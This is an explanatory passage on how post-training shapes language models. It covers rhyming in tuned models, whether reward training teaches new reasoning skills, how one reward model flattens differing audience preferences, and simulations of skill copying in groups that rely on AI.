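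Heuser then gave models the first five lines of existing poems, asked for the rest, and excluded answers that seemed memorized. For postwar poems, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60 per cent of the time and the base version about 10 per cent. Both versions had learned from the same text, so the tuned version's later training probably caused most of the difference. That training included both sample answers and ratings, and the result doesn't show which of them increased the rhyming.

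Heuser also argues that the training data does not over-represent rhyming poems, because poems found in the data rhymed no more often than poems not found there. But the test covered only established poetry collections. The training data might also contain amateur verse and song lyrics, which rhyme more often and could help explain why even the base version rhymed more than postwar poets did.

Rhyme helps a ballad singer remember the words. A model doesn't need this help, and its rhymes may instead reflect what the people who wrote or rated its training examples expected a poem to sound like.

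### Can rewards teach a model something new?

The formula can make a rare correct answer common, but only if the original model sometimes gives it. Researchers test a model's range by allowing it many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with a chance of p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After reward training, it solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99 to 50 per cent, because it now solves a narrower range of problems.

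*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern for six methods of reward training. The base models could already produce the tuned models' solutions, and the range of these solutions often shrank as training went on. Learning from a stronger model's solutions could instead widen the range.

Cai and colleagues found much the same in five models with seven or eight billion parameters. On maths competition problems, ordinary reward training lowered the success rate with 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions, and resumed reward training. This raised the success rate to 9.8 points above the base models'. After seeing the worked solutions, the model succeeded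 in some attempts at problems where it had always failed, so the scores for those problems were no longer all equal.

Other experiments show that rewards alone can produce new combinations of old skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers removed every puzzle that needed the pattern A/B + C, or a longer pattern built on it, and trained a small model on the rest. The model still learned to use the missing patterns. The base model could already write them, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle where they worked.

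*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studied questions that require a model to combine facts it has learned with facts in the prompt. Models trained on worked examples of such questions scored 90 per cent on familiar material and 18 per cent on new material. Reward training closed this gap only in models that had first mastered the two skills separately.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two groups of studies disagree because their models started with different abilities. If a model sometimes writes a complete solution, rewards make that solution more common. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, rewards may teach it the combination. If it lacks the skills, it needs more teaching first. In Qu's tests, small models that had mastered every step did not improve if they never wrote a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough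 to get them started. Qu also warns that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach some answers by luck, which would make its range look wider than it is.

### One reward for many audiences

A singer can change a song to suit the audience. If 60 per cent of villages prefer a ballad's sad ending and 40 per cent prefer its happy one, singers who adapt to their own villages will keep both endings in circulation.

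A reward model that learns from everyone's choices together gives the sad ending a slightly higher score. Under the rule that Ferbach and colleagues use for users' choices, a 60–40 split corresponds to a difference in reward of log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the original model writes both endings equally often, the formula gives the sad one odds of

(60/40)^(1/β)

The tuned model writes the sad ending 60 per cent of the time with a β of 1, matching the villages, and 98 per cent of the time with a β of 0.1. Millions of people may use the model with the lower β. Rewards usually depend on the request, so anyone who asks for a happy ending can still get one, but people who don't specify an ending will nearly always get the majority's choice.

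For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers. Reward models matched the ratings less well where the raters disagreed, even when the answers were of similar quality overall.

Simulated listeners would be a poor substitute for a varied audience, because a singer who relied on them would seldom learn that a song had failed. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared the musical tastes that language models produced for imaginary people with a survey of real people. The imaginary people liked far more genres than the real people did. In the worst case, a model overestimated the share who like folk music by 63.6 percentage points.

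Audiences' tastes also change with what they hear. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the work of Ferbach and colleagues to users whose preferences shift along with the model's output. This adds the risk that those preferences will drift, though the right choice of real data can help steer the outcome.

If people also learn their craft from such models, they may become more alike. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated a population in which everyone copies the most skilled person they can find. Copies usually fall short by an amount a, but they vary by an amount b, so a few learners may surpass their teacher. With N learners, the best typically improves on the teacher by

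b × log N − a

With 100 learners, a = 4 and b = 1, the best learner gains about 0.6 per generation. If learners let AI do most of the work, and this halves both errors and variation, the gain falls to 0.3. If they use AI only for advice, and this cuts errors by 20 per cent but variation by only 5 per cent, the gain rises to about 1.2. In the simulations, groups that let AI do most of the work were ahead at first, but groups that used it for advice overtook them after 18 generations.

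The researchers assumed these effects on errors and variation, so the simulation can't show how large they are in practice. It does show why the habit of letting AI do the work might spread anyway. Within a mixed group, people with this habit had higher average skill than their neighbours, who then copied them.
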